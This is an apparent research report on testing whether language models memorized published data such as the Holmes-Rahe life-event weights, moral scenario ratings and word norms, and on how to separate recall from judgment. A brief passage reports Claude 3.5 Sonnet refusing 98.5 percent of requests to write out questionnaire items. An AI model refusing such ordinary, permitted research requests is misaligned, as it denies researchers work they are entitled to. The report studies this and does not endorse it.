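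Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, ran the four recall tests on six open models, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS. None completed a single row of the Adult Income table, and the best completed 12 of 250 rows of the Titanic table. Some of these figures need care, because one model completed 182 of 250 iris rows in full but scored zero when it had to supply only the first token of each row. Both results can't be right if the scoring was the same.

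The researchers then made the task easier by hiding about a fifth of a row's columns and offering five sets of values to choose from, one of them correct. Now all the models in their summary table did significantly better than chance on both the Titanic and Adult Income tables. The researchers found such evidence for four of the eight public tables they tried, and none for a table they had made up.

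Silvestri and colleagues count a model as contaminated if it beats random guessing. A model could do that without having memorized the table, for example by knowing that first-class tickets cost more than third-class ones. They also compared the models with guessers that used how common each value was, and they disguised the column names and values to see whether accuracy fell. Accuracy fell on the Titanic table, but disguising the data keeps a model from using general knowledge as well as any memory of the table. Their results show that a multiple-choice test can detect knowledge that a recall test misses, but some of that knowledge may not come from memorizing the table.

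For larger models, *Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* (2025) offers a small example. Given a few rows of a table called Heart, GPT-4o supplied the column names and some realistic rows. Realistic rows are weaker evidence of memorization than exact copies, because a model can invent them from general information about heart patients. Accuracy scores also need the right comparison. In *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, Gorla and Puduppully (2026) found that a model's 94.9 percent accuracy at predicting strokes equaled the score it would get by always giving the most common answer.

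Larger models generally showed more signs of memorization in both the questionnaire study and the work on data tables. In the GPT-5 family, the success rate on keywords rose from 0.34 for the smallest version to 0.79 for the largest. Today's leading models probably recall at least as much as GPT-5 did, but the published tests don't cover them.

### Asking for the Holmes-Rahe weights

These methods carry over fairly easily to a table of 43 events and weights. A researcher could show a model several consecutive rows and ask for the next one. A correct weight alone would be poor evidence of memorization, because the table runs from the highest weight to the lowest in small steps. Always guessing one point less than the previous row would give the exact weight for 19 of the 42 rows after the first, and a weight within one point for 34.

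The name of the next event is much harder to guess. For example, "trouble with boss" comes after "revision of personal habits", and nothing in the first name would lead anyone to expect the second. The researcher should accept paraphrases, since copies of the table word the events differently, and should start from points throughout the table, not only the top.

A second approach is to name an event and ask what weight Holmes and Rahe gave it, then compare the model's exact matches with the number expected from a good guesser. If a model's guesses scatter around the true weights with a standard deviation of 8 points, it would be exactly right about 5 percent of the time, or roughly twice in 42 events (leaving out marriage, which most prompts give away). If the errors were independent, ten exact answers would happen by luck less than once in 10,000 attempts.

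A guesser who prefers round numbers would do better than that on some events, because 13 of the 42 weights are multiples of five. Exact matches on the other 29, which include 73 for divorce and 47 for being fired, are stronger evidence of memorization.

It would also help to ask for the "published weight" of events that aren't in the table, such as losing a driving licence. These events would serve the same purpose as the new data tables in Bordt and colleagues' tests. If a model gives a weight for the licence as readily and precisely as it does for divorce, its confidence is not evidence of recall, and only exact matches with the published weights count. If it answers 73 for divorce every time but gives a different number for the licence on each run, or replies that the scale has no such event, that is evidence of recall. Events outside the table have no correct published weight, so the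 answers can be compared for consistency and precision but not accuracy.

A multiple-choice version may detect memorization better in models that do badly on open questions. The wrong options should be close to the right one (say 23, 26, 31 and 34 for trouble with in-laws, which has a weight of 29) so that good judgment helps little. The right answer should also be the lowest or highest option as often as the middle one, or a model could score well by avoiding extremes. With five options and 42 events, random guessing would give about eight correct answers. Sixteen or more would be significant at the 1 percent level that Silvestri and colleagues used.

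### From remembering the weights to using them

A model that passes these tests has memorized the table but might not use it when asked how disruptive a divorce is. GPT-4's results on the diabetes and Titanic tables show that a memorized table can contribute almost nothing to one task and a great deal to another.

There are reasons to expect life events to behave more like the Titanic table. GPT-4's accuracy on that table dropped when the researchers altered both the passengers' names and the numbers. The model may have used the names to find the right row, though this is a guess because the numbers changed too. The name of an event could identify a row in a life-event scale in the same way, and a prompt that fixes marriage at 50 points to the Holmes-Rahe table almost as clearly as citing it would. The memorized number is also the answer itself, as it was with the share prices, so the model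 doesn't need to work anything out.

To test whether a model uses the table, a researcher could compare its ratings for events whose weights it can reproduce with its ratings for the others. Suppose a model can reproduce 25 of the 42 weights exactly. If its own ratings fall within two points of the table on those 25 events and miss by ten points on the rest, it is probably using the memorized weights. If its ratings are about equally close in both groups, memorization is contributing little. The comparison isn't perfect, because the events with memorized weights are likely to be the famous grave ones, which may be easier to judge. Asking for the ratings again on a different scale, with no mention of marriage, would help show whether the original prompt was cueing the memorized weights.

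A model that fails a recall test may still have memorized the data, partly because the result depends on how the model is prompted. In an ordinary chat, GPT-4 replied that it didn't know the column names of the FICO credit table and had never seen the data. Bordt, Nori and Caruana got the names by first giving it examples of the same task with other tables, which showed the model what to do without revealing anything about FICO. A check on the Holmes-Rahe table could likewise begin with completed rows from another published list.

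Refusals can also hide memorization. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 98.5 percent of requests to write out an item from the Big Five Inventory, answering only two of 132. Yet it supplied 73 percent of the missing keywords from the same questionnaire, the second-best result of the 21 models. Its score on the rebuilding task therefore reflects its refusals and is almost no evidence of what it had memorized.

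A model might also have learned from a table without being able to recite it. Bordt, Nori and Caruana asked GPT-3.5 to make up rows for the California Housing table. It reproduced the correlations between the columns closely, although almost none of its rows were copies. A model trained on the Holmes-Rahe weights could similarly have lost the exact figures but retained the rough order, with divorce near the top and holidays near the bottom. It would fail every test for exact weights, but the table would still influence its ratings.

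## Moral scenarios before and after rewording

Researchers can reword the items to check for memorization without relying on what a model can recite. The most detailed experiment of this kind used moral scenarios, short descriptions of good or bad acts that people rate for how ethical they are. Because these ratings measure ethics rather than gravity, the results apply to life events only if models treat the two kinds of item alike.

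### A correlation of 0.95

In *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, Dillion, Tandon and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 to rate 464 scenarios from five published papers, such as stealing a parking space or saving someone from an oncoming car. They first gave the model 16 other scenarios as examples. Its ratings correlated with the human averages at 0.95.

They also checked whether the model had memorized the scenarios. According to the blog post *How are those AI participants doing anyway?*, they gave GPT-3.5 the opening of a scenario and compared its continuation with the real one. The two differed, which they took to mean that the scenarios had not leaked into the training data. This is fairly weak evidence, because they didn't ask the model for the ratings, which are what it would need to recall.

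Even so, recall is less likely here than with the Holmes-Rahe table, because few people have a reason to reprint average ratings for scenarios such as stealing a parking space. GPT-3.5 also made mistakes that it would have avoided by reproducing the published ratings. It didn't condemn coaches who rooted for the opposing team, although people did, and it judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did.

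Dillion and colleagues suggested that moral scenarios may be easy for a model because the ratings depend on obvious features, such as an intention to harm and a vulnerable victim. They called their result an anecdote and based no strong claims on it. *AI language models cannot replace human research participants* (Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024) is one of the objections to the larger idea of replacing participants.

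### Small changes of wording, large changes of meaning

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, took 30 of the 464 scenarios and put them in the same format ("Person X ..."). They then wrote a second version of each that kept most of the words but changed the meaning, in one case by replacing a single letter.

They recruited 400 Americans through Prolific and kept the 374 who passed an attention check. Each person rated either the original or the reworded items on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). This design measures the effect of rewording directly, which the 2021 survey of life events could not do.

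Four models rated both versions ten times each. They were GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur, a version of Llama that other researchers had trained further on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments. (Schröder and colleagues describe GPT-3.5-Turbo as the model from the 2023 study, but Dillion and colleagues name a different version, text-davinci-003.) Both the people and the models were told that any strange wording was not an error.

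Here are six of the 30 pairs, with the average ratings before and after the change:

| Original act | Change | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | rightfully convicted | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Taking a shortcut on a marathon course to win | running on the course to win | −2.51 → 1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |
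| Closing the elevator before an elderly neighbor gets in | an elderly mosquito | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats | to kill rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Helping a man in a wheelchair across a busy intersection | into a busy intersection | 3.32 → 1.76 | 3.76 → 3.60 |

After rewording, people's average rating changed sign on eight of the 30 items, while GPT-4o-mini's changed sign on none. GPT-4o-mini's rating changed most on the item about traps, but it still rated killing rats as unethical.

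The next table gives the results for all 30 items. The first column of figures compares each rater's ratings of the two versions, so a lower number means rewording changed the ratings more.

| Rater | Original with reworded | With people, original items | With people, reworded items | Average shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.54 | – | – | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
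| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

The 0.54 in the top row also serves as a recitation baseline, the score a model would get by ignoring the changes and repeating people's ratings of the original items. On the reworded items, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini did no better than this baseline, and Llama and Centaur did slightly better.

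Noise in the human ratings can't explain the drop. With about 187 raters for each version, the noise ceiling for the reworded items is roughly 0.99. The human averages also varied less after rewording, with their standard deviation falling from 2.9 to 1.3 points. A narrower range makes a high correlation harder to reach, but the effect is small here. If GPT-4o-mini's errors had stayed the same size, its correlation would have fallen from 0.99 to about 0.95.

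The evidence against Llama and Centaur is weaker. Their ratings moved about half as far as people's, and their correlations between original and reworded ratings (0.80 and 0.83) do not differ significantly from the human correlation (0.54) after correction for multiple comparisons. Schröder and colleagues therefore ran a second test, predicting the reworded ratings from the original ones. Separate regression lines for people and model fitted significantly better than a shared line for both Llama (p = 0.007) and Centaur (p = 0.003). Both models' ratings therefore changed with the rewording, but not in the way people's did.

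Some of the human ratings are odd too. People gave a positive rating to helping a man in a wheelchair into a busy intersection, so some of them presumably missed the change or imagined a kinder reason for it. They also disagreed more about the reworded items, where the typical standard deviation was 2.2 points, up from 1.6. The AI company Imbue also reworded ethics items, and its *LLM ethics update* reports that human evaluators made many errors, often because they misread the scenario. A low correlation on reworded items can therefore reflect people's mistakes as well as the model's, although inattentive reading does not explain the results for the prisoners or the marathon well.

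### What a high correlation can hide

The correlation of 0.99 on the original items is high but easy to get, because people rated 16 of the 30 acts clearly good, 14 clearly bad, and none in between. A rater who gave every good act +1 and every bad act −1 would also correlate with the human averages at 0.99. This figure and the next few are calculated from the averages that Schröder and colleagues printed.

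GPT-4o-mini agreed with people much less within the two groups, where its correlation with the human averages was 0.56 for the bad acts and −0.09 for the good ones. Each group covers a narrow range of ratings, which makes a high correlation harder to reach, but the model's ranking of the good acts was essentially unrelated to people's. The two-way sort also accounts for its score after rewording. A rater who kept the same +1 and −1 for the reworded acts would correlate with people at 0.52, and GPT-4o-mini's correlation was 0.53.

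Matthew Grizzard and colleagues made the same point with a larger sample in *Scientific Reports*. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), they compared 940 people's ratings of 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations with predictions from text-davinci-003 and GPT-4o. The correlations were high, but the ChatGPT ratings differed clearly from people's in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse. GPT-4o-mini did much the same in the 2025 experiment, where 29 of its 30 original ratings were further from zero than the human averages.

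One model also gave only nine different ratings to the 60 situations and the other gave 16, while the human averages took 57 different values. The 60 situations form 1,770 pairs, and at least 171 of those must tie when a model uses only nine ratings. A model might likewise rate both events in a reversed pair from the Holmes-Rahe tables at 40, so having it choose between them is safer than comparing its separate ratings.

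Sorting items into just two groups is less of a problem for life events, since most of them fall along a single range from mild to grave. If the ratings have a bell-shaped distribution, splitting the items at the middle gives a correlation of only about 0.80 with the full ratings. But the problem would return with a set made up of a few catastrophes and a few nuisances, so researchers should also report the agreement within each group.

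### Memory or surface words

If a model's rating stays the same when the meaning changes, there are two main explanations. The model may still be recalling a rating it memorized for the old wording. Or it may be judging the sentence by its general vocabulary (a beard, an elder, a wounded soldier) without taking in the changed word.

Schröder and colleagues favor the second explanation. They argue that a model trained on text will treat sentences with similar wording alike, whether or not the meanings are similar. Their experiment doesn't rule out recall, because all 30 original items came from published studies. However, the ratings suggest that GPT-4o-mini wasn't repeating published averages, because then it should have got the order right among the good acts too. It could still have stored something coarser, such as that researchers use the sentence about the beard as an example of wrongdoing.

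Researchers could better separate the explanations by writing unpublished pairs of scenarios that differ by a word, as before, and collecting human ratings of both. If a model's ratings don't reflect the changes in these pairs either, memory can't be the reason, because the new scenarios have no published ratings. If its ratings reflect the changes in the new pairs but not in the published ones, memory becomes the better explanation.

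Suitable items are not hard to produce. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) uses 12 scenarios built from an unpublished collection to avoid contamination. GPT-4o edited the texts, though, so their style might be unusually familiar to a GPT model. For a similar reason, *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) uses dilemmas from MoralChoice instead of classic ones such as the trolley problem, which people have discussed widely online. But MoralChoice has been public since 2023, and a model trained after that may have seen it. Items like these need replacing for each generation of models.

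Despite the instructions, a model trained on the original sentence might also treat "to shave him" as a typing error for "to shame him". Asking the model to describe the event before rating it would help detect this. If it describes a shave and still answers −3.8, it hasn't misread the sentence, and the fault lies in how it arrives at the rating.

### Rewordings that keep the meaning

The opposite test changes the words but keeps the meaning. If a model then agrees less with people, recall is again a possible explanation, because the new words may no longer call up the stored rating. But the model's judgments may simply be sensitive to wording.

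Rewording a moral question can change a language model's answer. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* reports that ChatGPT argued sometimes for and sometimes against sacrificing one life to save five, although only the wording of the question differed. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, describes a study in which models tended to answer "no" more often than "yes", even when the dilemmas were logically identical. Such a preference can change a model's verdict when the question is reversed, even without memorization.

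Newer models appear more consistent. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) wrote two equivalent versions of each of ten moral scenarios and tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B on them. Every model gave both versions the same yes-or-no verdict in at least nine of the ten pairs, both with extended reasoning off or minimal and with more of it.

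With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way. The single changed verdicts may not be due to the rewording, because the models sometimes changed their answer when asked an identical question three times (on up to seven of Madur's 100 scenarios). A yes-or-no verdict would also not show a change such as −3 to −1 on a rating scale.

A bigger problem with reading this result as good judgment is that a model can pass even if its ratings don't respond to changes in meaning. GPT-4o-mini stayed on the same side of zero for all 30 of Schröder and colleagues' items, so it failed their test and would have passed one like Madur's for the same reason. A model has to keep its ratings steady when the meaning stays the same and move them when the meaning changes, and either test alone rewards the wrong behavior in some models.

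It is uncertain whether the 2025 result holds for the models of 2026. GPT-4 got most of Imbue's reworded items right, which suggests that more capable models detect such changes more often. But a model that detects a change may still not rate the reworded item as people would. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* describes a large study in which the training that turns raw language models into chatbots made them worse at mimicking people, and this effect grew with each generation.

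### Two life events reworded

Suppose a model rates "trouble with in-laws" at 29, its 1967 weight, but rates "friction with a husband's or wife's family" at 41. The two phrases mean nearly the same thing, so either the model recalled the 29 or its ratings depend heavily on wording.

Rewording an event with no published weight can help distinguish recall from sensitivity to wording. The researcher could compare the model's ratings of "trouble with neighbors" and "friction with the people next door". If the rating also moves by about 12 points, the model is probably just sensitive to wording. If it hardly moves, recall more likely explains the change in the in-laws rating.

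The researcher could also test ten versions of the item about in-laws, using the published phrase and nine new ones that should not appear in any copy of the table. If the published phrase gets 29 and the other nine all get around 41, recall would explain the difference. If the ten ratings are scattered and 29 does not stand out, wording is the better explanation. A rating of 29 for all ten would not rule out recall, because the model might link the event to its published rating however the item is phrased.

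Adding "after twenty years of separation" to "death of a spouse" changes the meaning of the event. Most people would presumably expect such a death to disrupt daily life much less. A business partner's death can serve as the unlisted event. The invented ratings below show how three kinds of model might answer. The third kind recalls a weight where it can and judges the other events itself.

| Event | Judgment | Surface words | Recall |
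|---|---|---|---|
| Death of a spouse | 88 | 88 | 100 |
| Death of a spouse after twenty years of separation | 45 | 86 | 100 |
| Death of a business partner | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Death of a business partner after twenty years without contact | 15 | 48 | 15 |

The first two rows alone would not distinguish surface matching from recall very well, because both models barely change their ratings. The business partner row does distinguish them, because the model that matches on surface words still ignores the twenty years, while the model that relies on recall has no memorized weight for a business partner and has to judge how grave the event is.

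The word "separation" complicates the scenario because marital separation is itself an event in the 1967 table, with a weight of 65. A model that answered 65 might have recalled that row by mistake. The scenario could avoid the word by describing a spouse whom the person last saw twenty years ago.

Neither example has human ratings yet, so the expected answers are guesses. People might rate the death of a long-separated spouse above 45 because of shared children or an old quarrel that can no longer be settled, so a model that answered 70 could be right. A researcher would need to give each version to a separate group, as Schröder and colleagues did, because people who saw both might exaggerate the difference.

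The two examples also need very different numbers of raters. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 28 points, 100 people per version would be enough to estimate the difference between the two averages to within about 8 points. That is precise enough to detect a fall of 20 or 40 points for the separated spouse. Showing that the new phrase for in-laws changes the average rating by no more than 3 points would require about 670 people per version, even if the two averages came out equal.

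## Word ratings by language models and the recall explanation

Researchers have also looked for recall in ratings of single words, where they have thousands of items instead of 30 or 43. Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, publish these ratings as word norms. Some norms measure concreteness, which is how directly people can perceive what a word stands for with their senses, so "table" rates high and "freedom" low. Others measure valence, which is how good or bad the thing is, or familiarity, which is how well people know the word. Psycholinguists mostly use the norms to choose words for experiments, for example to make two lists equally concrete.

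Like the Holmes-Rahe weights, word norms are published averages, and models now reproduce them well. *Crowdsourced and AI-generated age-of-acquisition (AoA) norms for vocabulary in print* describes familiarity estimates from OpenAI's GPT-4o that correlated with human ratings at 0.72 to 0.87, about as well as human datasets correlate with one another.

The main difference between word norms and the Holmes-Rahe weights is that people copy the weights more often. The Glasgow norms contain nearly 50,000 averages (about 5,500 English words on nine scales), and magazines don't print individual ratings such as the concreteness of "ribbon". A model is therefore much less likely to have memorized a word's rating than the Holmes-Rahe weight of divorce. Even if models don't recall word norms, they may still recall the Holmes-Rahe weights.

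### GPT-4 on six published datasets

Trott (2024), in *Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic datasets?*, gave GPT-4 the items from six datasets, one per request, with nearly the same instructions that the human raters had read. Its ratings correlated positively with people's on all 24 of the qualities tested. These are some of the results:

| What people rated | Spearman correlation with GPT-4 |
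|---|---|
| Similarity of two words | 0.86 |
| Relatedness of a word's meanings in two sentences | 0.82 |
| Concreteness | 0.81 |
| Valence | 0.76 |
| Familiarity | 0.71 |
| Arousal (how exciting or calming) | 0.66 |
| Iconicity (how far a word's form resembles its meaning, as in "slurp") | 0.59 |
| Dominance (a sense of control) | 0.39 |

OpenAI doesn't disclose its training data, so GPT-4 could have seen most of these norms. The exception is the iconicity ratings, which Trott chose because they seemed likely to be hard for a language model. They were published in 2023, after OpenAI had trained GPT-4, but an older, smaller set of iconicity ratings already existed, and GPT-4 could have repeated those.

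The older ratings can be used to estimate how well a model would do by reciting them. For the words in both sets, they correlate with the new ratings at 0.48 when people heard the words and 0.55 when they read them. GPT-4's Pearson correlation with the new ratings was 0.63, probably higher than it would have achieved by repeating the old ones. The comparison is approximate because the 0.63 covers all the new words, including those without older ratings. But Trott also found that GPT-4's agreement with people didn't depend on whether a word was in the earlier datasets.

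GPT-4's mistakes are further evidence against recall. It rated opposites, and pairs such as "win" and "defeat", as more similar than people did. A model that repeated the published similarity ratings would not be expected to make that mistake. Trott also used a published method to check for contamination and found no sign of it, though Conde and colleagues warn that such methods can miss memorized data.

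### Newly recruited raters

In a follow-up, *Large Language Models and the Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Trott, 2024), Trott recruited about 700 people to rate items from four of the same scales. Trott wanted to find the "number needed to beat" GPT-4, which is the number of people whose ratings must be averaged before the result matches the published norms better than GPT-4 does.

| Scale | GPT-4's correlation with the norms | One person's, on average | People needed |
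|---|---|---|---|
| Relatedness | 0.80 | 0.78 | 2 |
| Concreteness | 0.80 | 0.67 | 3 |
| Iconicity | 0.60 | 0.37 | 5 to 8 |
| Valence | 0.75 | 0.55 | 11 |

(The first two columns of figures are Spearman correlations. With Pearson correlations, no group of raters beat GPT-4 on valence, while on relatedness it did no better than one person.)

GPT-4's agreement may have been weakest on iconicity because that scale is harder, since the table shows that individual people also agreed much less with its norms. Another possible explanation is that recall raised the other scores, because only the iconicity norms were newer than GPT-4's stated training cutoff of September 2021.

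The study scored both GPT-4 and the new raters against the published averages, rather than using the new ratings as held-out norms. If GPT-4 had memorized those averages, it had an advantage that none of the new raters had, and the number of raters needed to beat it would be too high.

Even a small advantage could change the result. If each rater correlates with the norms at ρ and the raters are equally reliable, the average of k raters correlates at about

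√[kρ² / (1 + (k − 1)ρ²)]

With ρ at 0.67, two people should reach 0.79 and three should reach 0.84. GPT-4 scored 0.80, so it takes three people to beat it. If recall added just 0.02 to that score, GPT-4 would have scored 0.78 without it, and two people would have been enough.

Trott could have used the new raters' averages as the standard and scored both GPT-4 and the old norms against them. This might still have settled little, because people's views of whether a ribbon is a physical object hardly change. The old norms would predict the new ratings so well that even an excellent judge could not do better. Life events are easier to test, since the ratings of foreclosure and the death of a friend changed a lot between 1967 and 2021.

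### Scatter, ambiguity and disagreement

In *Contextual assembly of lexical functions in large language models*, Kello, Bruna and Thao (2025) tested whether models rate words by recall or by generalization, which is close to what this report calls judgment. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and a Gemini model from Google to rate 390 words on 11 scales. Each model rated the words ten times, with the words shuffled into new lists of 78 each time. For the more advanced models, about half the correlations with average human ratings were above 0.9. Kello and colleagues give three reasons why recall doesn't explain this agreement.

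The models didn't give the published numbers. The prompts allowed decimals, so a model could have answered with an exact average, but most answers were whole or half numbers. Only the mean of the ten answers came close to the human average.

A model could produce the same pattern by sampling around a memorized value. If it had memorized an average of 5.4, it might answer 5 six times and 6 four times, which averages 5.4. The lack of decimals is also weak evidence against recall, because a model can learn from precise ratings and still answer in whole numbers. Conde and colleagues report that GPT-4o still preferred whole numbers after further training on 2,000 ratings that included decimals.

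Most of the variation in a word's ratings remained when Kello and colleagues set the models' randomness to zero. It fell by only 18 to 25 percent for the GPT models and 4 percent for Gemini. The remaining variation came mainly from the other words in the list. A model could still round a memorized value up in one list and down in another, but recall would then have to depend on the surrounding words.

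Kello and colleagues also point to the ambiguous scales. Agreement was weakest for arousal, dominance and humorousness, whose instructions left room for interpretation. For example, a humorous word could be hilarious or laughable. On scales where people disagreed more with each other, the correlation between people and models tended to be lower (r = −0.32).

A weaker match with human ratings on ambiguous scales is harder to explain by recall. The published average for an ambiguous scale is a single number, and a model that had memorized it would match it perfectly however much the raters had disagreed. A model judging the words would have to choose an interpretation, and might not choose the one most people did.

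The statistical support is weak, however. The reported t-value of −2.35 implies nearly 50 data points, so the calculation must have counted each of the 11 scales several times, presumably once per model. With 11 independent points, the same correlation would give a t of about −1.0, which is far from significant.

Imprecise memory could also produce weaker agreement on the ambiguous scales if their averages cover a narrower range. Suppose a model recalls every average with an error of about half a point. If the true averages have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the model's ratings would correlate with them at 0.95, but if the standard deviation is 0.7, the correlation would be only 0.81. Comparing error sizes across scales, instead of correlations, would help test this.

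A similar check is possible with life events. "Change in financial state" could mean a windfall or ruin, while "death of a spouse" is much clearer. A model that reproduces the published table should match both weights equally well, but a model that judges the events should usually be less accurate on the vague one.

The third reason is that the models' ten ratings of a word tended to vary more when people disagreed more about that word, with correlations between about 0 and 0.5. Kello and colleagues argue that a model can't use a memorized standard deviation to control how much its answers vary across separate requests.

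That is reasonable, but the ends of the scale could produce the same correlation. On a scale from 1 to 7, ratings that average 6.8 can't have a standard deviation above about 1.1, while ratings that average 4 can have one as high as 3. Ratings from both people and models would therefore tend to vary less for words with extreme averages, even if the models had memorized those averages. The analysis didn't adjust for this, so testing the argument requires comparing words with similar average ratings.

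### Rearranged lists and reversed scales

Kello and colleagues then tested whether the surrounding words affect how well the models' ratings agree with people's. They used the Lancaster norms, which record how strongly people associate words with each sense and part of the body. In one condition, the models rated words in the same lists that the human raters had seen. In the other, each list contained words with similar human ratings for vision or for the mouth, starting with the highest-rated words.

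The average correlation rose from 0.35 to 0.61 for vision and from 0.46 to 0.59 for the mouth. Kello and colleagues argue that the original lists should have helped if the models were recalling ratings. But the published study didn't print those lists, as they acknowledge, so there is little reason to expect the lists to prompt recall. The sorted lists may also have revealed part of the answer, because the researchers used the human ratings to sort them. The experiment shows that the models weren't simply looking up a fixed number for each word.

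A reversed scale might reveal recall more clearly. In one set of arousal norms, raters used 1 for excited and 9 for calm, and the researchers reversed the averages before publishing them. *Machine individuality* (2026) gave models the raters' version of the scale. A model that recited the published averages would put the words in the opposite order from the one requested.

For life events, a researcher could ask for ratings on a reversed scale, where 0 means the most readjustment and 100 means none. A model that answered 73 for divorce would be repeating the Holmes-Rahe weight without adjusting for the reversal. But a capable model could recall 73, subtract it from 100 and answer 27, so this test would detect recall only in models that repeat the published number unchanged.

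### Published data that models don't reproduce

In their last experiment, Kello and colleagues asked the models to estimate how many milliseconds people take to start reading a word aloud. Psychologists have published such times for decades, so the researchers argue that a model relying on recall should reproduce them at least as well as it reproduces ratings. The models' estimates accounted for only 10 to 15 percent of the variation in reading times between words, while four simple properties, including a word's length and how common it is, accounted for 34 percent.

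The argument assumes that a model memorizes times as readily as ratings, which may not be true. But the result fits other evidence that models don't necessarily recall data that is online. In *To Words and Beyond*, Clark, Arriaga and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o mini and two open models on reading times from the Natural Stories corpus, which are free to download. Without further training, the models explained at most about 5 percent of the variation in those times.

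The models' estimates of word memorability were also unrelated to the published scores. This is weaker evidence, because the word scores come from a 2025 paper and the GPT-4o mini version dates from 2024, so it may not have been trained on them. The Natural Stories paper, by contrast, appeared in 2021.

Both studies make it less likely that models agree well with published concreteness ratings because a file of those ratings was in their training data. The studies are less relevant to the Holmes-Rahe table, which is widely copied. Kello and colleagues also say that published data may have influenced their models in undetected ways.

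### Searching and filtering training data

The developers of a few models, including Pythia, OLMo 2 and Apertus, publish all their training text. Researchers can search that text for the published ratings, test the model on words whose ratings don't appear in it, or train a new model without the test material. Conde and colleagues recommend using open models where these perform well enough, but say that commercial models still match human ratings better.

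Surprisal measures how unexpected a word is to a language model. People read unexpected words more slowly, yet surprisal from larger models predicts reading times less well. One suspected cause was that larger models had memorized the test passages, so their surprisal values for those passages were too low. *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal* (Oh, Zhu and Schuler, 2025) tested this by searching the training text for the passages and by training models without them.

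Oh and colleagues searched two collections of training text, with about 300 billion and 8.7 billion tokens (words or parts of words), for passages from five reading-time corpora. For each passage, they found the longest stretch that also appeared in the training text. Only the Provo corpus had passages that appeared in full in both collections, and most of those with heavy overlap appeared fewer than ten times.

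Oh and colleagues then trained three models, with 28 to 162 million parameters, on 20.9 billion tokens that shared no more than 11 tokens in a row with any test passage. The larger models still predicted reading times less well on all five corpora, so memorized passages can't be the whole explanation for the original finding. When the researchers trained the models further on the test passages, the larger models' predictions worsened more, so memorization would have exaggerated the finding.

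Oh and colleagues searched for the passages but not for people's reading times. A search for life-event ratings would have to look for the weights as well as the event names, since a model can learn the phrase "trouble with in-laws" from ordinary text. Their method also misses paraphrases. The Holmes-Rahe weights have changed less than the wording, so a search for 100, 73, 65 and 63 in that order, with a few words between them, should find many of the reworded copies.

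Such a search would almost certainly find the table, but it could also count how often each event appears beside its 1967 weight. If a model matched the 1967 weights more closely for events with higher counts, but didn't match the 2021 ratings more closely for those events, that would be good evidence of recall.

*Updating the German Psycholinguistic Word Toolbox with AI-Generated Estimates*, a 2026 conference abstract, proposes choosing two open models, checking whether their training data excludes existing word familiarity ratings, and comparing the models' estimates with German children's reading times. It gives no results. It describes the available data on German word familiarity as limited and fragmented, so there should be less for a model to memorize than in English. The comparison with reading times can't show whether a model recalled the ratings, because memorized ratings might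 predict reading times just as well, so that question depends on the training data check.

Training a model without the Holmes-Rahe table would be the cleanest test, but a model as small as Oh and colleagues' probably couldn't give sensible ratings, and a much larger one would be expensive. A cheaper test would be to invent weights for events outside the scale, train an existing model further on them, and then ask it how disruptive those events are without mentioning the table. If its ratings moved toward the invented weights, that would show that a memorized table can influence judgments. The effect might be larger than in ordinary training because the model would have seen the table more recently.

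### Applying the norming guide to 43 events

In their guide, Conde and colleagues recommend checking a model against human ratings of about 1,000 items, preferably ratings the researchers collected themselves. They find that 10 to 15 raters are usually enough for a reliability above 0.9. Life events would probably need more raters. If ratings of the same event have a standard deviation of 28 points and the events' averages vary as much as they did in 2021, 15 raters would give a reliability of about 0.85, and about 24 would give 0.9. At the guide's rate of 1,000 ratings an hour, each person would rate the 43 events in under three minutes.

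New ratings of the old events wouldn't remove the confound, because the 1967 weights correlate with the 2021 ratings at 0.89. The guide also recommends checking words without published ratings, and for life events this matters more than using new raters. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* prompted models to reproduce published questionnaires, and the same method works with a short list.

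The guide recommends a separate request for each item, so that one answer can't influence the next. It advises researchers who use a list to run it in two different orders and to suspect such an influence if the two sets of ratings correlate below 0.96.

The guide also suggests averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, where the developer makes these probabilities available. For life events, the probabilities could also reveal recall. A model that estimates divorce at around 70 should give 72, 73 and 74 similar probabilities. If it gives 73 a much higher probability than 72 or 74, it has probably memorized the published weight.

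Further training on human ratings is less practical with only 43 events. The studies that Conde and colleagues describe trained the model on 2,000 or 3,000 words and tested it on others. Training on even half of the events would leave too few for a useful test, and training on the published weights would introduce the confound that the researcher wanted to remove.

A short list also makes correlations imprecise. With 43 events, a correlation of 0.89 has a 95 percent interval from about 0.80 to 0.94, while with 1,000 items it would be from 0.88 to 0.90. If a model scored 0.90 on the 43 published events and 0.80 on 43 new ones, the drop would be the kind expected from recall, but it wouldn't be statistically significant. A researcher would need about 115 events in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of that size.

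## Appraisal ratings of described events

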